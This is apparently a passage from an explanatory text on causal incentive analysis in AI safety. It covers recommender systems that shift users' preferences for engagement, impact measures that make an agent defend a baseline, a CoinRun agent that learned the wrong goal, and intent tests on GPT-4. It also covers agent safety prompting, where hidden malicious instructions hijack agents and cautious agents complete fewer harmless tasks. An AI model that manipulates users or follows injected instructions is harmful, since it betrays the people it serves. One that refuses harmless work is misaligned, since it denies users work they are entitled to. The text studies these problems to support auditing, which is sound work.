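A policy baseline requires predicting how users would have changed under recommendations they never received. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to make these predictions from ordinary records of what a system offered and what users chose.

Their model estimates a user's current preferences from her history. An assumed rule converts those preferences into the probability that she will choose each item on offer, and training adjusts the estimates until these probabilities fit her actual choices. To predict the effect of an untried recommender, the researchers use it to select items, simulate the user's choice with the model, add that choice to the history and repeat.

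They call the changes that would occur under random recommendations "natural" shifts. The ideal baseline would be a user who could see and consider everything available, but no such user exists. Random recommendations at least remove the system's control over what a user sees.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They trained some recommenders on engagement alone, and others to maximise the sum of three engagement scores, one each under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. The table gives the true scores for each recommender.

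| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement only, long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores, long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| All three scores, long-term, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The long-term recommender trained on engagement drove users towards one region of the preference space, where their choices were easier to predict. Its users came to like content they would not have liked before their preferences shifted. Adding the other two scores largely corrected this, even when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. In the directly comparable case, the loss of engagement was about 30 per cent, which few companies would accept willingly, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

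The combined objective also still includes real engagement, so a path through the user's opinions remains. In the example with an initial click rate of 0.5, suppose her initial and natural opinions are both the unshifted ones. Provocative posts then score 82 + 50 + 50 = 182, still higher than the 180 for neutral posts. Removing the incentive completely would require leaving out the real engagement term.

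The experiment has other limits, most of which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real users change for more complicated reasons. They also assumed a rule connecting preferences to choices, although their estimates remained fairly accurate when they made this rule somewhat wrong.

### Penalising the change itself

An impact measure takes a more direct approach. It keeps the original objective but subtracts a penalty for the distance between the delicate variable and its baseline:

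```
score  =  true clicks  -  weight × distance(opinions, baseline opinions)
```

Suppose provocative posts shift the user's opinions by one unit and the weight is 30. With an initial click rate of 0.7, provocative posts now score 86 − 30 = 56, less than the 60 for neutral posts. The impact measure therefore prevents the side effect that the path-specific objective allowed, but only if the weight is large enough. With a weight of 20, provocative posts would score 66 and again beat neutral posts.

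The penalty also adds a path from the posts through the user's opinions to the score. As Carey points out, this gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable the designers wanted to protect. Suppose the baseline is the user's initial opinions, and a friend is about to shift her opinions by one unit. The recommender can avoid the penalty of 30 by manipulating her into keeping her original opinions. It would replace ten neutral posts with ones that pull her back, and lose at most 6 clicks.

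A baseline that predicts her opinions under neutral posts would include the friend's influence, so the recommender would no longer gain by cancelling it. But the recommender would still lose if it let her opinions depart from the prediction for any reason connected with its posts, even if she had discovered an interest through them and was glad to have it.

Carey advises choosing between the two methods according to what worries the designers. If they fear deliberate manipulation but are content for users to change in other ways, a path-specific objective is more suitable. If they know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from that, an impact measure is better. For instance, they may want the recommender to suppress material from political extremists who are trying to radicalise its users. Designers who use an impact measure need to be confident that the baseline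 is right, because the agent will actively defend it.

Impact measures can be easier to estimate. Measuring how far one user's opinions moved from where they would have been requires a counterfactual, but an experiment can compare the distribution of opinions among users who saw different feeds. However, this comparison can miss large changes in individual users' opinions. For example, the distribution would stay the same if a recommender turned half its left-wing users right-wing and an equal number of right-wing users left-wing.

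Designers can also set limits instead of a penalty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total, relative to a reference policy, and another on the shift at each step. Unlike a penalty, a limit cannot be outweighed by extra clicks, but the system can still manipulate people within the limits.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

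All these methods compare the user with a version of herself that the system did not influence, and critics can object that no such version exists. A recommender has no obvious way of doing nothing, since a blank page, a chronological feed and a random feed would each affect the user differently. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even the "natural" users drifted, and they moved away from the region that the engagement-driven recommenders pushed people towards. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, so a baseline that suits an adult may be wrong for a child.

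The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a company uses its present feed, which is already full of provocative posts, as the baseline. The baseline opinions are then the shifted ones, and provocative posts get 90 hypothetical clicks. If users with shifted opinions still click on 60 per cent of neutral posts, provocative posts score higher under the repaired objective, even at the lower initial click rate.

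This objection undermines the inference from "no incentive to manipulate" to "good for the user". It does not affect the proof that a path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive, which holds for any baseline that does not depend on the system's posts. The objection is more serious for impact measures, which give the system a reason to keep people at the baseline.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines whether a better choice of objective could avoid the problem. It models a person whose way of evaluating outcomes changes over time, partly because of the system, and compares eight objectives. Applied to a recommender, they are:

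| Objective | How it judges the posts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the user's opinions at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | By the opinions she ends up with | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial | By the opinions she started with | Can lock those opinions in, or change them as a side effect |
| Natural shifts | By the opinions she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
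| Constrained real-time | By her current opinions, but allowing only policies that leave their natural course unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | By the immediate reaction | Can favour clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of opinions that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Allows only policies that every possible set of her opinions rates at least as highly as inaction | May allow only inaction |

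Serving someone's original wishes can change him. In one example, Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he now rates every further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him because every optimal policy moves his preferences away from their natural course. Their definition is therefore closer to an impact incentive than to an instrumental control incentive, which is why an objective can pass Farquhar's test and fail theirs.

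In another example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but once he has changed he rates each one at 100. Bob originally wants the system never to show him such posts, but after changing he always wants to see them. Most people would side with the original Bob. If the posts were instead lessons that a pupil disliked at first and later valued, many would side with the later self, even though the numbers and arrows could be identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

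Their unambiguously desirable objective requires that neither of the two Bobs be worse off than if the system did nothing, so designers don't have to choose between them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. They suggest that when this happens, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

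## Checking a verdict against its assumptions and against behaviour

A proof that a new objective removes an incentive does not apply to a trained system that has learned to pursue a different goal. The table lists this and the other main ways a graphical verdict can mislead.

| What goes wrong | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is unknown or has changed | Changing one variable affects another that the diagram places out of its reach | Test all plausible diagrams, and repeat the experiments after deployment |
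| The graph admits an incentive that the system lacks | Expected utility stays the same when the variable stops responding to the decision | Calculate the incentive from the functions and probabilities |
| The strength of the incentive is unknown | A harmless system and a harmful one have the same diagram | Estimate how much utility depends on the influence |
| No experiment can measure the defining counterfactual | Models that fit every experiment give different answers | State further assumptions, calculate bounds or use a testable definition |
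| Other agents respond strategically | Performance falls once people learn the system's policy | Give those agents their own decisions and utilities |
| The system is not optimal | It does worse than a simple rule with the same inputs | Model its limits, or test the trained policy directly |
| The system learned a different goal | It sacrifices the training objective when the two goals conflict | Separate the goals during training and testing |

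### Unknown structure and unknown strength

Carey's thesis contains no AI experiments. In its last chapter, he asks why only a handful of researchers have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. One likely reason is that developers often don't know enough to apply them. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, for example, they need to know either how the recommender models its own influence on users or how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most advanced systems don't use an explicit causal model, and data about users can be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original.

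A modeller who is unsure about several causal arrows can draw them all at once, provided they don't form a loop. An extra causal arrow cannot close an open path, so if the criteria rule out an incentive in the diagram with all the arrows, they also rule it out in any version that leaves some of them out. But adding an information link can make another observation useless, as with the coin and its sensor, so the modeller has to test the diagram with and without each doubtful information link.

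Carey's second concern is that graphical criteria show whether an incentive is present, but not how strong it is. Consider two platforms with the same diagram and the same instrumental control incentive. On both, users click on 60 per cent of neutral posts and 70 per cent of the first 20 of 100 provocative posts. On the first platform, the shift in users' opinions raises the click rate for the other 80 provocative posts to 90 per cent. On the second, it raises the rate to only 71 per cent. Provocative posts are optimal on both platforms, but the shift in opinions accounts for 16 of the 86 clicks on the first and only 0.8 of the 70.8 clicks on the second.

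Carey suggests starting with a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of looking for applications of the concepts. Suppose the problem is getting a system to explain its decisions. Response incentives can show which facts would change an optimal decision, but researchers also need to know how much each fact matters and whether the system can report its reasons.

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

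Response, instrumental control and impact incentives are all defined by comparing outcomes that cannot occur together, such as a variable's values under two different policies. This matters for anyone who wants to measure an incentive, but it doesn't affect a proof that an incentive is absent, because the proof covers every model with that graph.

Suppose a recommender can show either of two feeds, and each feed makes half of the users angry. Angry users adopt extreme opinions, calm users keep moderate ones, and a user clicks if her opinions match her mood. So every user clicks, whichever feed the recommender shows.

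To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinions, we imagine showing a user one feed while giving her the opinions she would have had under the other. If both feeds anger the same people, everyone still clicks and there is no incentive. If each feed angers exactly the people the other leaves calm, nobody clicks and the incentive is present. Models of the two cases predict the same results for every experiment on the feeds, moods and opinions. Showing a user one feed after the other would help tell the cases apart only if the first feed had no lasting effect on her.

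Carey suggests either assuming some independence between the variables or finding definitions that are easier to test. In this example, assuming that a user's moods under the two feeds are independent would give a click rate of one half, but that number would come from the assumption rather than the data.

### When other agents adapt

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch first combined causal graphs with game theory in multi-agent influence diagrams, according to Benthall and Lujan. Hammond and colleagues (2023) developed this work into causal games, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities.

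Suppose half of the messages a bank receives are fraudulent. The word "urgent" appears in 90 per cent of the fraudulent messages and 10 per cent of the honest ones, so a filter that blocks messages containing the word is right 90 per cent of the time. Once the fraudsters learn this and stop using the word, the filter blocks only honest messages and is right 45 per cent of the time.

A single-agent diagram cannot predict this change because it treats the fraudsters' choice of words as a chance node, whereas a causal game treats it as a decision. The usual solution is an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Here, the fraudsters must use "urgent" exactly as often as honest customers do. If they used it more often, the filter would block messages containing it, and they would do better to leave it out. Using it less often would lead the filter to let those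 messages through, so they would do better to include it. The word therefore has no value to the filter in equilibrium, although its information link survives pruning.

Some games have several equilibria, and an incentive may be present in one but not in another. The modeller then has to check each equilibrium or justify expecting a particular one.

### When the trained system departs from the model

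Some verdicts depend less than others on the system being optimal. When the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive, the proof covers poor policies as well as optimal ones. But a partly trained system may still use a variable that has no response incentive.

One remedy is to include the agent's limits in the model. Benthall and Lujan's framework can represent the utility an agent loses by thinking and remembering. In the coin-calling game, for example, a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.3 to the expected utility of an agent that cannot see the coin. If the effort of reading the sensor takes away 0.35, the agent does better to guess. An analysis that left out this loss would wrongly predict that an optimal agent uses the sensor.

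A system can also become very capable while learning the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Ward and colleagues describe an experiment by di Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin and found that the trained agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. Agents trained with coins in many places did learn to collect them. A diagram with the coin as the utility correctly describes how both kinds of agent were trained, but it describes the goal of only the second kind.

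A similar mistake is to draw a reward as a utility because a prompt mentions it. Su ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the models' resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect of wording, but it shows why a modeller should check that a promised reward changes behaviour before treating it as the system's objective.

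### Testing intent by guaranteeing an outcome

The CoinRun experiments suggest a way to study an agent's goals without knowing them in advance. In Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the tester observes what the agent does, then guarantees one of the outcomes the agent produced. If the agent now behaves differently, that outcome was part of its reason for acting.

When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent with more varied training no longer headed for the end of the level once it had the coin, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

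Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition of intent if the agent acts optimally after every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. In principle, the tester must also consider combinations of outcomes, since an agent may have several reasons for acting. This quickly becomes impractical, because ten outcomes can be combined in 1,023 ways.

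They demonstrated the test on OpenAI's GPT-4:

- A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.
- The researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana himself. When he mentioned an apple instead, it continued to hint.
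- The researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey", then changed its strategy once he had said it.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

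These demonstrations used individual prompts, and Ward and colleagues report no success rates. An auditor would need to repeat each test many times and include irrelevant changes as controls, such as the apple in the banana test. She would also need to describe the situation with the same variables the model uses, which is difficult to verify.

### Asking an agent to draw its own diagram

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses diagrams to change an agent's behaviour instead of predicting it. A language model first uses functions based on PyCID, the software library for causal influence diagrams, to draw a diagram of its task. The utility nodes must include safety as well as helpfulness. A written description of the diagram then goes into the agent's prompt, with an instruction to consider the consequences before acting. After each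 step, the agent can update the diagram.

The researchers tested this method on three sets of tasks: controlling a mobile phone (MobileSafetyBench), running code (RedCode-Exec) and handling explicitly harmful requests (AgentHarm). The table gives the percentage of risky or harmful tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused. The figures in the second column are calculated from the reported improvements.

| Benchmark | Existing safety prompt | Diagram with updates | Diagram without updates |
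|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 26% | 80% | 37% |
| RedCode-Exec | 31% | 47% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 74% | 87% | 85% |

Updates made the biggest difference on the phone tasks, where risks often appear partway through. In one, a user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the earlier messages turned out to be about planning a theft. In the code tasks, the danger was usually present from the start. Even with the diagram, GPT-4o successfully ran harmful code in 42 per cent of the RedCode-Exec tests, compared with 54 per cent under the existing safety prompt.

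The method also helped agents resist malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts. With it, GPT-4o avoided 7 of 10 such attacks, up from 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided all 10, up from 7. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 0 to 1, and Qwen2.5 stayed at 3. The malicious instructions sometimes led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams, so an attacker may be able to corrupt the diagram as well as the agent.

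Each action cost about three times as much with the method. On the code tasks, using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost without making the results much worse. Some agents also became less helpful on the phone tasks, completing up to 14 per cent fewer harmless requests, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

The results are good evidence that the whole procedure makes these agents more cautious, but weaker evidence that causal analysis helps them. The software checks the diagrams for loops and disconnected parts, but not for false arrows. The agent reads the diagram as text, without using graphical criteria to find incentives. Hahm and colleagues tested the effect of removing the updates, but not of removing the arrows. Comparing the diagram with an equally detailed list of possible consequences, updated just as often, would show whether the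 arrows matter.

### What robust behaviour reveals

Carey and Ward et al. both discuss a theorem that might help auditors who lack a diagram. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep its utility high when conditions change, the agent must account for whatever directly affects that utility, then whatever affects those causes, and so on.

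The theorem concerns an agent with one decision and a known utility. An experimenter can change any variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value, and can choose between such changes at random. If the agent has an optimal policy for every mixture of changes, those policies together determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned models. For example, a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average may have no effect on the agent's policy.

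In Carey's garden, suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the grass is healthy. An experimenter turns the sprinkler on and then, with probability 1 − q, replaces the grass with unhealthy grass. The agent knows q but cannot see the grass. If the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9q, so the agent should guess "healthy" once q exceeds about 0.56. If the arrow runs from the grass to the sprinkler, turning the sprinkler on does not affect the grass, so the probability is 0.5q and guessing "healthy" is never strictly better. The experimenter can therefore work out the arrow's direction from the value of q at which the agent changes its guess, but not from the original table of probabilities.

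An imperfect agent's behaviour gives a less precise estimate. If the agent can lose up to 0.1 in expected utility, it might change its guess anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.61. An experimenter who treated the point where it switched as optimal would estimate the effect of watering as somewhere between 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. Weak causal arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small losses.

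#### Later extensions

The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This assumption holds for the grade predictor but excludes any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on something other than the utility itself. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that affect their environments, such as industrial robots, and gives an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from their optimal policies.

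In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can achieve many different goals, rather than agents that can adapt to changed environments. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and follow instructions with several steps. A tester can learn which of two goals is easier to achieve by letting the agent choose between them. For example, a tester could ask a robot to attempt an action 100 times and let it choose between two goals, succeeding more than 70 times or succeeding 70 times or fewer. A competent robot would choose the more likely result, so the tester could estimate the action's probability of success by repeating the question with other numbers in place of 70.

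If the agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent would, the theorem bounds the error in each recovered probability P:

```
error  <=  square root of [ 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) ]
```

Here δ is measured relative to the best possible agent's chance of success. For an agent with δ = 0 that can handle 51 steps, the tester can estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the margin of error rises to 0.14. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the margin is about 0.02 even with δ = 0, so the tester may be unable to distinguish the event from an impossible one, which is a serious limitation for an auditor concerned about rare accidents.

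Richens and colleagues also prove that no such recovery is possible for an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, because its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Giving an agent a short horizon to limit its ambition could therefore make its knowledge harder to infer from its behaviour.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot observe everything. Agents that randomise must still learn about their environment. Cifuentes also shows that agents must contain a world model even if they are less general than the original theorem required.

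#### What an auditor can use

These theorems do not show that a particular system has a causal model that an auditor can inspect. Carey points out that real systems cannot respond appropriately to every possible change, so they may not have a complete model. Whatever causal knowledge they have may be spread across thousands or millions of numerical weights. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one. In the theorems, an agent has a world model if someone could work out the model from the agent's behaviour, even if no separate component stores it.

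Testing the agent thoroughly enough may also be impractical. The auditor can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, reverse it, set it to yes or set it to no. With four options for each variable, ten variables allow more than a million combinations, not counting random mixtures of them. If the auditor had to make these changes in the real world, she could measure their effects without consulting the agent. The method is more useful if the agent can respond to a description or simulation of a change.

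Even then, the recovered model may leave out what the auditor wants to know. In the 2024 theorem, the model covers only variables upstream of the utility, so an agent need not have learned about side effects that do not affect its objective. Carey adds that the theorem provides the results of interventions but not the counterfactuals that define incentives, so an auditor could not use it to determine whether the two feeds anger the same people.

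The auditor also has to know the agent's goal before she can infer its model. Richens and colleagues explain that planning uses a goal and a model to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find a goal. Their method uses a policy and a goal to find a model. If the auditor assumed that the original CoinRun agent was trying to collect the coin, she could wrongly infer that it believed the coin was always at the end of the level. To avoid this mistake, she needs separate evidence about either the agent's goal or its beliefs.
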